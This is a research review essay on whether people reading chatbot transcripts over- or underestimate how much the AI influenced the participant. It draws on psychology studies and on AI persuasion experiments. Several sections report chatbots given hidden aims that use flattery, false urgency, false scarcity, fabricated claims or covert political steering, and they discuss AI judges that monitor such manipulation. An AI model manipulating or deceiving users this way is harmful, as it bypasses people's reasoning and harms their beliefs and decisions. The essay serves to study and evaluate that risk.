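In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an AI tried to persuade people in several scenarios, one of which involved a donation. Participants who rated the AI as more persuasive were more likely to have gone along with it, and those who felt more autonomous were less likely. So people's impressions of a conversation are somewhat informative about how it influenced them. But they gave these ratings after making their decision, and someone who has just agreed to donate may call the AI persuasive because that makes the donation seem sensible.

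*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) also suggests that reported and measured influence can move together. When the researchers led people to see a model as politically biased, it persuaded them less, and they were less likely to call it persuasive (d = −0.31 for the stronger of two treatments). These are group averages, so they don't show that individuals knew how much their views had changed. The warning about bias could also have made people reluctant to admit that the model had made good points.

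*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports an experiment with 266 participants, some of whom debated a controversial topic with a model that argued for its own position. Participants' opinions hardly changed on average, but the model's position shifted substantially. A conversation like this would be a good test of whether readers overestimate influence, because someone who assumes that an AI's arguments work would wrongly expect the human's opinion to have changed.

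The chatbot's behaviour might change the size of the gap. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments in which people discussed divisive political topics with AI models. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o about gun control, and one group's chatbot was instructed to validate what they said. According to the article, flattering chatbots made people more inclined to think themselves better than average. The experiments did not measure whether people thought themselves better at resisting influence, but if the effect extends to that belief, people would be especially likely to underrate a chatbot's influence on them after it had flattered them.

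## How reading a transcript differs from answering a survey about others

Most evidence for the self–other gap comes from asking people about others in general. Reading one person's conversation with a chatbot is a different task. Some of the differences should make readers less likely to overestimate the chatbot's influence, and research on requests and police interrogations suggests that readers might sometimes underestimate it.

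| | Survey respondent | Reader of a transcript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person they judge | An imagined average person | One real person, through what that person typed |
| Exposure to the message | A guess | Certain |
| Reaction to the message | Imagined | Partly visible in replies, objections and concessions |
| The message itself | Often a description or a single text | Every argument the chatbot made |
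| Outcome | Usually unknown | Sometimes known, from ratings or the participant's last messages |

The reader's biggest advantage over a survey respondent is probably seeing the participant's replies. If someone answers the chemtrails chatbot with "my brother services aircraft and there are no tanks", the reader has a reason to doubt that the argument worked. But if a participant just types "ok" five times, the reader knows little more about them than a survey respondent knows about an imagined average person, and may fall back on the same assumptions.

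### From the average person to a particular one

People tend to rate their own abilities and character more favourably than those of an average peer, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) pooled 291 samples with over 950,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.78 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 78% of people rate themselves above the average peer. Many people presumably also want to think they are hard to manipulate, so this effect may contribute to the self–other gap.

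The effect shrinks when people compare themselves with a particular person. Across seven studies, *Personal Contact, Individuation, and the Better-Than-Average Effect* (Alicke and colleagues, 1995) found that people favoured themselves less when they compared themselves with a specific individual than with "the average college student", and less still when they had personal contact with that individual. The researchers ruled out several explanations, including that the individual was more vivid, seemed more similar or had communicated something to the person judging.

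A reader of a transcript judges a specific individual but has no contact with them, so studies of the better-than-average effect predict a smaller bias than in a survey, though not the smallest possible. However, those studies measure how people see their own qualities, not how much a message influenced them. The bias could also shrink because people rate themselves more modestly, which would not improve a reader's estimate of someone else.

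Research on the third-person effect supports the same conclusion. *Perceived self-other differences in persuasibility* (Duck, Hogg and Terry, 1998) reports that two earlier experiments by Duck and Mullin found larger self-other gaps for vague others than for specific ones, and for distant others than for close ones. It also describes research on misfortunes such as illness, in which people thought themselves less vulnerable than the average person but not less than a sibling, parent or close friend. Friends and relatives are both specific and close, so that comparison can't show whether specificity or closeness matters. The participant in a transcript is specific but usually a stranger.

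Even trivial information about a stranger may affect the gap people see between their own susceptibility to persuasion and the stranger's. Duck, Hogg and Terry asked 121 Australian students about their preferences, such as portraits or landscapes, and told them they would judge people whose tastes were either similar to theirs or different. The students then watched six television adverts, and saw a larger gap when the others had different tastes. A transcript reveals much more than a preference for landscapes, including the participant's spelling, slang and politics.

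In a second experiment, with 102 students, once the researchers had drawn attention to group membership, information about individual tastes made no difference to how students judged people in their own group. So readers may not always treat the participant as an individual, even when reading that person's own words. A reader who has decided that the participant is "a conspiracy theorist" might judge conspiracy theorists in general and pay little attention to the objections the participant raised.

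### Readers can be persuaded too

A survey respondent may know a message only from a short description, but a transcript reader sees every argument the chatbot made and so could be persuaded as well. This is most likely when the arguments are true but one-sided, as when Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to use only accurate claims. A reader who checks each claim and finds it correct might believe the conspiracy a little more.

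Such a reader would probably be more willing to call the participant's change of mind legitimate. It is harder to predict how large the reader would estimate that change to be. Someone who finds an argument convincing may expect it to have convinced the participant too, and give a high estimate. Or they may now find the conclusion so obvious that they think the participant hardly needed a chatbot to reach it, and give a low estimate. Like the people in Douglas and Sutton's studies, the reader may not notice that their own mind has changed.

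If an evaluator tells readers that the chatbot had a hidden aim, the warning should protect them from its arguments. Like the students Cohen and colleagues studied, they might still expect the chatbot to influence other people. They could be partly right, because the participant was not warned.

### Taking people's words at face value

People tend to assume that a speaker believes what they say, even when they know the speaker had a strong outside reason to say it. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias. *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967) is the classic demonstration. In the first experiment, 51 American students read a short exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). Some read that the writer could choose which side to take, and others that the instructor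 had assigned it.

| | Essay in favour of Castro | Essay against Castro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writer chose the side | 59.62 | 17.38 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.10 | 22.87 |

If the students had fully discounted the assigned essays, the two averages in the bottom row would be about the same. They differ by 21 points, half the 42-point difference for essays whose writers had chosen their side. The students disagreed most about the writer who had to defend Castro, with a standard deviation of about 12 points in their estimates, compared with about 4 for the writer who had to criticise him. Some students discounted the essay almost entirely, and others seem to have largely ignored the fact that the side was assigned.

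The students may have been partly justified, since a writer who can produce good arguments for Castro on demand might be slightly more sympathetic to him than one who can't. Jones and Harris also worried that some students had missed or doubted the information about the assignment, so they ran two more experiments. People again inferred attitudes from speeches that the speaker had not chosen to give.

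This bias could make a reader overestimate or underestimate the chatbot's influence. A reader who takes a merely polite "you've convinced me" literally will think the participant's belief changed more than it did. But a reader may also identify the new belief correctly, accept it as the participant's own considered view, and underestimate how much the chatbot contributed to it.

Seeing the participant's ratings from before and after the conversation would correct much of a reader's error about what the participant believes, but the reader could still underestimate the chatbot's influence.

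The comparison with assigned essays is also imperfect, because a chatbot's argument gives a participant a reason to believe a claim, while an instructor's order only gives a student a reason to write one. Readers are therefore right to treat agreement with a chatbot as stronger evidence of belief than an assigned essay, though it's hard to say how much stronger.

The fundamental attribution error may be one reason people overrate influence on others, but its effect on a reader depends on which trait the reader has in mind. Readers who see the participant as gullible will easily believe that the chatbot changed the participant's mind, while those who see someone with strong convictions will think the participant decided alone.

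### Underestimating the pressure to say yes

Other research finds that people expect others to be influenced less than they are. *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others* (Bohns, 2016) describes many studies in which participants asked a total of more than 14,000 strangers for various things, such as filling in a questionnaire. The participants underestimated how likely strangers were to agree by 48% on average, because they didn't appreciate how awkward it is to refuse.

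Those participants were predicting the success of their own requests, so they may have been nervous or modest. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) tested people with no stake in the request. American police can legally search without a warrant if a person voluntarily consents, and Sommers and Bohns wanted to know whether judges can tell how free that person felt.

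In the first study, an experimenter asked 103 students to unlock their phones and hand them over so that the experimenter could take them out of the room and "check for some things". All but three did. Another 100 students sat in the same lab and only imagined the request. Of these, 27.6% said they would hand over their phone, and 14.1% said a reasonable person would.

The students who faced the request also felt less free to refuse. They rated their freedom at 3.28 out of 7 on average, while those who imagined the request expected a reasonable person's rating to be 4.11. This difference is large by the usual standards (d = .81), though much smaller than the difference in behaviour.

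A transcript of these encounters would have shown very little of this. According to the experimenters' notes, 56 students handed over their phones without hesitation and 15 hesitated but said nothing. Another 28 asked at least one question, often just to clarify the instructions, and only two students in the whole group voiced unease or objected. A reader would have seen a polite request and a quick yes, and could easily have concluded that the students didn't mind.

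In a second study, telling people that they could refuse did not significantly reduce the number who agreed or make them feel freer. Sommers and Bohns also compared records of traffic stops in Los Angeles with people's predictions, and found that drivers agreed to searches far more often than predicted. In a later paper, *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (2024), they extended the result to other kinds of search and other groups of people.

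Like survey respondents, the students who imagined the phone request had no record of a particular person to judge. They judged a "reasonable person" in general, yet they greatly underrated the request's influence, so a vague "other" doesn't always make people overrate influence. They also thought a reasonable person would be less likely to comply than they would, which is the opposite of the usual third-person finding. But that difference did not appear in the second study, and "reasonable" may have made them think of a sensible person instead of an average one.

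### Requests and arguments

A request for a phone differs from an argument about chemtrails because students could hand over their phones while still thinking it was a bad idea. They felt the pressure themselves, so they knew more about it than the people who only imagined the request. Someone whose opinion changes during a conversation may feel no pressure and may not notice the change. The phone studies are a reason to believe participants who say they felt pushed, but not to trust their reports of how much their beliefs changed.

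The comparison is closer when a chatbot tries to get someone to do something, such as make a donation or buy a sponsored product. The outcome is then a decision, and people might agree partly to avoid saying no. Refusing a chatbot should still be easier than refusing a person, because the user doesn't have to turn anyone down face to face.

Research on email suggests that this could matter a great deal. In *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016), 45 students each asked ten strangers to complete a questionnaire, either face to face or by email. The students who asked in person underestimated their influence, expecting 5.1 strangers to agree on average when 7.2 did. Those who sent emails hugely overestimated theirs, expecting 5.5 to agree when 0.2 did.

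Some of the emails may have gone unread, and unread emails are poor evidence of how persuasive email requests are. A second experiment reduced this problem by asking people who had already agreed to a paid questionnaire to also check a document for grammatical mistakes, without pay. On average, 5.4 out of seven people agreed in person and 2.4 by email. The students had predicted 4.4 and 4.1, so the direction of their error again depended on the medium, with too low a prediction in person and too high a prediction by email. However, the email figures came from only 44 people, whose answers the researchers resampled to fill out the groups.

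In both experiments, the students knew that a request is easier to refuse by email. In the second, the researchers also measured trust and found that the students had not foreseen how little recipients would trust a stranger's email. This result is hard to extend to chatbots because people often trust them, even though they also communicate in writing. The unwarned participants in Smith and colleagues' experiment trusted theirs. A reader who assumes those participants were as wary as people emailed by a stranger would probably underrate the chatbot's influence.

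### Judging a recorded confession

The closest tested equivalent to judging a chatbot transcript is judging a police interrogation. In a series of experiments led by the psychologist Daniel Lassiter, people watched or read an interrogation and judged whether the suspect had confessed voluntarily. Like readers of AI conversations, they were outsiders judging a record of one party trying to get something from another.

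Several of the experiments re-created the interrogation of Bradley Page, an American student whose confession helped convict him of killing his girlfriend. Detectives falsely told Page that someone had seen him near her grave and that his fingerprints were on the murder weapon. He became confused and asked whether a person could "blank it out". They told him this was common and suggested that he imagine how he might have done it. He invented an account and took it back two hours later, when he learned that the police considered it a confession. Many experts think the confession was false.

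Page's case resembles the chemtrails conversation more than a request for a phone does, because both involved invented evidence and Page at least began to doubt his own memory. But he was in police custody, talking to people with power over him, whereas a participant can close a chat at any time.

In *Criminal Confessions on Videotape*, Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues (2001) showed 138 students the same re-created confession from one of two camera angles. One camera faced the suspect, as is usual in police recordings, and the other showed the suspect and the detective equally. Students who saw mainly the suspect gave the confession an average voluntariness rating of 19.01 on a scale from 3 to 27, compared with 17.14 among those who saw both men equally. The camera angle did not reliably affect how truthful the confession seemed.

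Camera angle makes a modest difference, but it can affect a verdict. In *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions* (Lassiter, Geers and colleagues, 2002), 205 mock jurors watched a filmed trial of about three hours that included the confession. Of those who saw the confession with the camera on the suspect, 31% voted to convict, compared with 15% of those who saw the suspect and detective equally. In a second trial, with 42 jurors, the conviction rate was 35 percentage points lower when the camera faced the detective than when it showed both men.

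The effect has been hard to remove. *Further Evidence of a Robust Point-of-View Bias in Videotaped Confessions* (Lassiter, Beers and colleagues, 2002) reports that it persisted when viewers had a group discussion, when they were warned about the camera, and when they had to press a button each time something important happened. Lassiter, Ware and colleagues (2009) also found it with real police recordings.

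People who read a transcript seem to avoid the usual bias towards seeing a confession as voluntary. In Lassiter's first experiment, they judged the confession much like people who saw mainly the detective. In later experiments, they judged it much like people who saw the detective and the suspect equally. In both cases, they saw more pressure than people who watched mainly the suspect. So an evaluator has some reason to prefer a full transcript to a video of the participant's face.

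The experiments don't establish how much pressure a transcript reader ought to see, because nobody knows how voluntary Page's confession was. The best evidence on accuracy comes from the case of Peter Reilly, who was convicted of killing his mother before new evidence showed that he couldn't have done it. Lassiter and colleagues report that people who watched the interrogator were more likely to judge, correctly, that Reilly was innocent, and less likely to call his confession voluntary. But viewers who pay attention to the interrogator might also see coercion when a guilty person confesses freely, and the Reilly case can't show whether they do.

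Text may not have an equivalent of a camera angle. *Camera perspective bias in videotaped confessions* (2006) presents evidence that the effect arises from how people visually take in a scene, which would limit it to video. If drawing attention to one party has a similar effect in writing, an evaluator could cause it by accident. Highlighting every manipulative phrase in the chatbot's messages would be like pointing the camera at the detective, and readers might see more influence. Showing only the participant's messages would be like pointing it at the suspect. Chatbots also tend to write longer messages than their users, so even an unedited transcript might draw more attention to the chatbot.

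### When to expect each error

Readers are most likely to overrate a chatbot's influence when its techniques, such as false urgency or heavy flattery, are easy to see. Akbulut and colleagues' results suggest that such cues are a poor guide to whether the persuasion worked.

Transcript readers are also likely to overrate the AI's influence when the participant seems weak or unlike them. A lonely teenager or somebody who writes in broken English may strike a reader as easy to persuade. That impression may be right, since vulnerable people may really be easier to influence, but the reader makes a mistake by relying on it and ignoring replies in which the participant plainly disagrees.

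A bad outcome should have a similar effect. People tend to judge a decision more harshly when it turns out badly, and a reader who learns that the participant lost their savings may look for someone to blame. The loss is weak evidence that the chatbot influenced the participant, who might have made the same investment without it. A belief that the reader finds absurd may have the same effect, as the bias blind spot predicts.

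Readers of a transcript are more likely to underrate a chatbot's influence when it is friendly. Sommers and Bohns note that American judges often treat an officer's conversational tone as a sign that a person felt free to refuse a search, although most students in their experiments complied with a polite request. Lassiter and colleagues summarise similar research on "soft-sell" interrogation, in which the detective offers sympathy and excuses. Mock jurors recognised that a confession made under such treatment was less than voluntary, but they gave the pressure too little weight in the verdict and still held the suspect largely responsible.

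Gradual steering is probably also easy to miss. The detectives questioning Page asked him to go over his story several times before they asked him to imagine the killing, and no single step looks as strange as the result. A chatbot that moves over twenty messages from "pensions are confusing" to "put it all in this fund" may never write a sentence a reader would mark as manipulative. Readers should find the change easier to see if they compare the first message with the last than if they judge each message in turn.

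The most misleading transcripts may be those in which participants give reasons for their new view. Page supplied the details of his own confession, and the Californian voters in Pronin's account sincerely explained positions they had copied from their party. When participants put an argument in their own words, it looks like their own conclusion, even if every premise came from the chatbot. The reader would barely notice the chatbot's influence, even if it had changed their minds completely. The participants may still have thought hard about the argument, and the influence may be legitimate.

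These conditions often occur together. Flattery, for instance, is both a persuasion technique and a way of being friendly. Readers may overrate its effect if they recognise the technique, or underrate it if they take it for ordinary politeness.

Across many conversations, readers' overestimates for blatant persuasion and underestimates for subtle persuasion could cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blatant conversations move participants by 5 points on average and subtle ones by 15, while readers estimate 12 and 8. If there are equally many of each, the true average and the readers' average are both 10, even though the readers wrongly judged the blatant conversations to be more influential.

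## Whether readers' judgments match what happened to participants

To find out whether readers make these errors, researchers would need to show people real conversations, ask how far each participant's belief moved, and compare the answers with the participants' own ratings. None of the studies below did this with human readers, so their evidence on how well a human reader would do is indirect. Some asked readers whether a conversation was manipulative. Others asked AI models to estimate the change in belief, or asked participants what they thought of the chatbot they had talked to.

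### What annotators have to answer

Three students read each of the 4,000 short film-script dialogues in *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). They first said whether the dialogue contained "elements of mental manipulation". If they said yes, they picked the manipulator's techniques from a list and said whether there were "any victims resulting from manipulation". If they saw a victim, they also chose which of the victim's weaknesses the manipulator had exploited.

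The question about victims comes closest to addressing influence, but it doesn't define "victim". One student might answer yes because a character gives in, and another because a character is targeted, even if that character isn't influenced. Neither has to say how much anyone's mind changed, and nobody could check this with film characters. The students also answered this question only for dialogues they had judged manipulative, so they never considered whether a dialogue that seemed harmless had influenced someone.

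In 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues (73%), all three students agreed on whether there was manipulation. If they had answered at random but said yes as often as they actually did, they would have agreed on about 33%. The students' actual agreement was moderate, and Wang and colleagues expected no better because they consider the judgment very subjective.

An AI reader saw manipulation much more readily. While choosing dialogues for the dataset, the researchers checked 1,378 that GPT-4 had flagged as manipulative and agreed with it on only 464. GPT-4 is now an old model, and it was seeing manipulation too often, which isn't the same as overestimating influence.

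### Manipulation scores and belief change

Shen and colleagues tested whether manipulation scores predict how far people's beliefs move. Each of their 1,035 participants, from the United States and Britain, picked an everyday question such as "Should I start investing?" They then rated a related claim from 0 to 100, for instance that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. They rated the claim again after five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o.

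The study had six conditions. In four of them, GPT-4o had a hidden aim and could choose from a few manipulative tactics, such as flattery or false scarcity, each time it replied. The aim was harmful in two of these and beneficial in the other two. In the remaining two conditions, GPT-4o had no hidden aim and gave balanced advice. Within each pair, one version used a profile of the participant's personality, values and circumstances, and the other gave generic advice.

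Participants' ratings moved 15.7 points on average, counting movement in either direction. The harmful aims roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief.

The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using instructions from earlier projects on detecting manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with the size of the belief change (−.05 to .04), including the score based on MentalManip (−.02). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a reliable correlation of .137, but it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in belief change.

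These results don't show that the detectors failed to detect manipulation. Even a perfect detector could have had a correlation of zero here, because good advice changes minds too. If balanced conversations moved people as far as manipulative ones did, knowing which conversations were manipulative wouldn't help predict how far people moved. Shen and colleagues likewise say that the detectors classify language and were never meant to predict behaviour.

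Noise could also hide a real link. Some of each participant's change is drift or careless use of the slider, and counting movement in either direction makes all of it look like influence. Someone who wanders from 60 to 50 for no reason counts as having moved by 10 points. Noise weakens a correlation roughly as follows:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the measured change)*

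If the two reliabilities were .6 and .4 (invented but plausible values), a true correlation of .20 would appear as about .10. With 1,035 conversations, sampling error could easily reduce a correlation as high as .10 to the observed .04, so a weak link may exist for some of the detectors. A strong link is unlikely unless the measurements were far less reliable than assumed here.

The weak correlations also shouldn't be called a third-person effect, because GPT-4o scored tactics and truthfulness and did not estimate how far anyone's belief had moved. A score of "manipulative" can't overestimate or underestimate a 15-point change in belief.

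Human readers had only a small part in the study. Two trained annotators rated 17 conversations to check that the chatbot had followed its instructions, but they did not estimate belief change. Their ratings for manipulation, on a scale from 1 to 5, matched exactly in about a third of the conversations.

### Models that predict the change

Shen and colleagues did ask AI models the more relevant question. Four models predicted each participant's second rating from the transcript, the claim and the first rating. In the last column, errors are positive when the prediction was too high on the 0–100 scale and negative when it was too low.

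| Model | Correlation with actual change | Average size of error | Average error, counting direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | .46 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .44 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | .41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | .38 | 15.6 | −0.1 |

The correlations are much better than those of the manipulation scores, but the errors are large. Guessing "no change" every time would have been off by 15.7 points on average, which is how far the ratings moved. GPT-4o beat this guess by a little over a point, DeepSeek roughly matched it, and Gemini and Llama did slightly worse. All four did somewhat better than the guess on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily. So the models could partly predict who moved and in which direction, but were poor at predicting how far.

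Even the correlations may overstate how well the models can judge persuasion from a conversation. A participant whose first rating is 95 has little room to go up, and people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the second time. A model could therefore predict some of the change from the first rating alone. The study doesn't separate this from what the models predicted using the conversation.

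Shen and colleagues describe GPT-4o as underpredicting belief change and Gemini and Llama as overpredicting it. We can learn little from these average errors about whether a model overrates influence in general, because the study included chatbots pushing towards harmful beliefs and chatbots pushing towards beneficial ones. Suppose one participant's belief rises by 20 points and another's falls by 20, and a model predicts a rise of 10 and a fall of 10. Its average error is zero, although it underestimated both changes by half. A model whose predictions are always 3 points too high would overestimate the influence of chatbots that raise a belief and underestimate the influence of those that lower it.

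Giving the models the participant's age, job, personality and values did not consistently improve their predictions. The models did worst when the chatbot tailored its arguments to the participant and had a beneficial aim, with correlations of .18 to .34. GPT-4o did best when the chatbot tailored its arguments and had a harmful aim, with a correlation of .54. Shen and colleagues suggest that belief change is easier to predict when the persuasion is more obvious.

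Human readers might make quite different errors from the models. They may know from experience how people sound when they are only being polite, but may have prejudices about who is gullible. Newer models could also do better than these four, which were already well behind the best when the study came out.

### Simulated users

Researchers can also have a model play a participant instead of reading about one. *From Synthetic to Human* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) compared 1,200 real people with 1,200 simulated people based on the real participants' data and 1,200 invented ones. Each participant either read a fixed message or talked to a chatbot that tried to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour, such as using less plastic (*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, preprint, 2025).

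The simulated and invented people changed their stance significantly, while the real people barely changed theirs. The simulations based on real participants came closer to the real results but still exaggerated the effect.

This result would be expected if the models had learned from human writing that persuasion works on other people. But a model that plays a participant isn't judging anyone from the outside, and it may simply be more agreeable than a real person. The result is still a warning, because the persuasion here had almost no effect and models seem to overrate messages that fail, at least when they play the participant themselves. Douglas and Sutton's experiments used only messages that worked, so they could not show whether people overrate failed messages too.

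Simulated users can also make a chatbot look more manipulative than it is with real users. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in conversations with simulated participants than in those with humans, probably because simulated and human participants behave differently. An evaluator who tests a chatbot only on simulated users could therefore overestimate both how often it manipulates people and how well the manipulation works.

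### More manipulation, similar results

Akbulut and colleagues' own experiments provide stronger evidence about cues, because the researchers randomly assigned some participants to a more manipulative chatbot. In both versions of the chatbot, Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of an issue and had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to support a policy. The researchers told one version to use manipulative cues, including false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. They gave the other no such instructions and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

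An AI judge checked the conversations about public policy for eight kinds of cue and found at least one in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they strengthened participants' beliefs, reversed them, or got participants to sign a petition or donate part of their payment.

The instructions did matter in some other conversations. The more manipulative version strengthened more beliefs about investments and reversed more preferences between two health supplements. The researchers didn't count cues in those conversations because they had checked the AI judge only on public policy.

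The outcome measures were also coarse. A belief counted as reversed if it crossed the midpoint of the scale, so a move from 45 to 55 counted but a move from 5 to 45 did not. The more manipulative chatbot could therefore have shifted beliefs further without reversing more of them. It may also have used guilt and urgency where the other version used evidence, in which case any small gain from those cues could have been at least partly offset by the missing evidence.

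Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change the participant's belief, contrary to what those cues suggest. Belief change was more likely when the chatbot maligned some group or made participants doubt their surroundings. None of the cues was reliably linked to signing a petition or donating.

These links don't show that fear puts people off, because the chatbot may have turned to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting. Either way, a reader who takes a frightening message as a sign of strong influence will tend to misjudge the size of the effect in conversations like these.

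### What participants noticed about the chatbot

Participants in the conspiracy experiments were poor judges of whether the AI was misleading them. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, 26.5% of the AI's checkable claims were plainly false when it promoted a conspiracy, compared with 11.8% when it argued against one. But participants thought the AI was about equally biased in both cases.

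Participants also rated the misleading AI as more collaborative, at 0.83 on a scale from −2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative), compared with 0.41 for the AI that argued against conspiracies. They said the misleading AI told them more that they hadn't heard before. The researchers point out that participants had chosen theories they half believed, so an AI that argued against the theory was also arguing with them.

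This preference may not be general. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments, excluding conversations in which the AI didn't follow its instructions, participants rated the AI that argued against conspiracies slightly better overall. The later experiments used other models or told GPT-4o to stick to the truth, so the ratings probably depend on the particular chatbot. These ratings also don't measure whether participants thought the AI had influenced them.

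Checking the facts would help a reader tell which AI was misleading people, but not how far it moved them. In the first experiment, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a conspiracy still raised belief by 10.7 points, close to the overall average of 13.6. A reader who expected lies to produce the largest changes would also be wrong, because the AI moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a conspiracy and 7% when it promoted one.

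Relying on the chatbot's instructions without reading the transcript would be even worse. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracies, but it argued against them in 62.5% of those conversations. On average, belief fell by 14 points. Someone who knew only the instructions would have wrongly expected belief to rise.

The fourth experiment also suggests that people don't always express their new beliefs. Participants wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When Claude Opus 4.6 promoted the theory, their belief rose by 23.2 points, but the share who would publicly post in its favour rose by only 8.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Across all the models, that share fell by 23.9 points when the AI argued against the theory. People may be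 more embarrassed to promote a conspiracy in public than in a private chat. A reader who judges only by what participants write could miss a belief they keep to themselves.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, also found that people are bad at spotting falsehoods. Their participants discussed political issues with AI systems or human persuaders, including champion debaters. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

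The number of claims that a fact-checker could check did predict persuasion well. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with AI and some with humans, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of accurate claims alone predicted it less well.

An experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues supports this. When they limited the AI to replies about as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 percentage points. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. So they noticed when they were getting less information, even though they couldn't tell whether it was true.

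Counting claims might therefore be a better way to estimate influence than looking for tricks. The exposure rule, by which people assume that more messages have more effect on others, may also be roughly right for this kind of conversation. But the 89% describes averages of hundreds of conversations or more, so counting claims might not show which individuals changed their minds.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

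The exposure rule did much worse in a field experiment. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they secretly told it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs or personal finances.

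At the end of the eight weeks, some of the people who had used the normal chatbot had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who had no such persuasion.

| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in attitude | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Seemed to be trying to persuade | 0.13 | 1.55 |
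| Seemed biased | 0.12 | 1.28 |

If the question had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by about 21 percentage points and the covert arguments by about 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Most of the covert group saw very little of the argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of their conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. But low exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who received at least one argument. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

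Someone who asks for help with a household budget and gets a hidden plug for a political policy has a fair complaint, and a reader might reasonably call it manipulation. But the reader could easily go on to assume that such a sly method must work well, and would then greatly overestimate its influence. The error would grow if an evaluator searched for conversations that mentioned basic income and showed readers only those, because they would never see the other 96.6% of conversations.

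The participants' own impressions were more sensible. They rated the chatbot's intent to persuade much higher in the open conversation, which did persuade them much more. The ratings differ by about the same factor as the effects, but this is probably a coincidence, since participants were rating intent and not influence. They had also agreed to join a study that might show them persuasive content, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users.

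Covert persuasion is not always weak. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, participants' beliefs changed substantially on average after they talked with a chatbot that had a hidden aim, and they generally trusted it. But they had come for advice on the subject it was steering them on, and the whole conversation was about that subject. In Velez and colleagues' study, by contrast, the covert chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 for the open one.

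Timing probably contributed as well. Participants rated their views minutes after the open conversation, but the last covert argument might have been weeks earlier. The covert effect seemed larger, at 0.10 standard deviations, among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, although they weren't randomly assigned to this group.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points when they contacted the same people five to ten months later. A reader who guessed 13 points would be close to the immediate effect but would greatly overestimate the later one. An evaluator who asks how much a conversation changed the participant's mind should therefore specify how long after the conversation they mean.

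### Judging harm with no measurement

Outside experiments, there is often no rating to compare a reader's judgment with. Sharma and colleagues had none for the 1.5 million Claude conversations they studied. They used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the reader. It rated how far each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, from "none" to "severe". It rated the potential to distort beliefs as severe in about 1 in 1,300 conversations.

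To validate the model's ratings, the researchers compared them with human ratings, and more than 95% were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The test also compares one reader's judgment with another's. If people and models both assume that flattery works, they will agree whether or not the user believed the flattery.

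Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had really happened, such as users who acted on a false belief or regretted following the AI's advice. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, since many people who regret something never return to tell the chatbot.

But the same model made this judgment from the same transcripts, so it isn't an independent check on the first one. Signs of real harm were more common among users the model had rated as vulnerable or strongly attached to the AI. These users may well be easier to influence, or the model may be more likely to find signs of harm in their messages because it rated them this way.

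Regret is also weaker evidence of influence than it seems. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later said things like "it wasn't me". They may be right, but someone whose message to a former partner went badly has a motive to blame the chatbot, even if they would have sent something just as unwise without it.

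## How the bias would change a verdict, and how to test and correct for it

A reader who calls a conversation manipulative has usually gone through three steps. The reader first estimates how much the chatbot influenced the participant. They then infer, from the amount of influence or from visible techniques such as flattery, that the chatbot bypassed the participant's reasoning. Last, they apply a threshold, such as "bad enough to report". Readers may never put the first estimate into words, but an error in it can still change the verdict.

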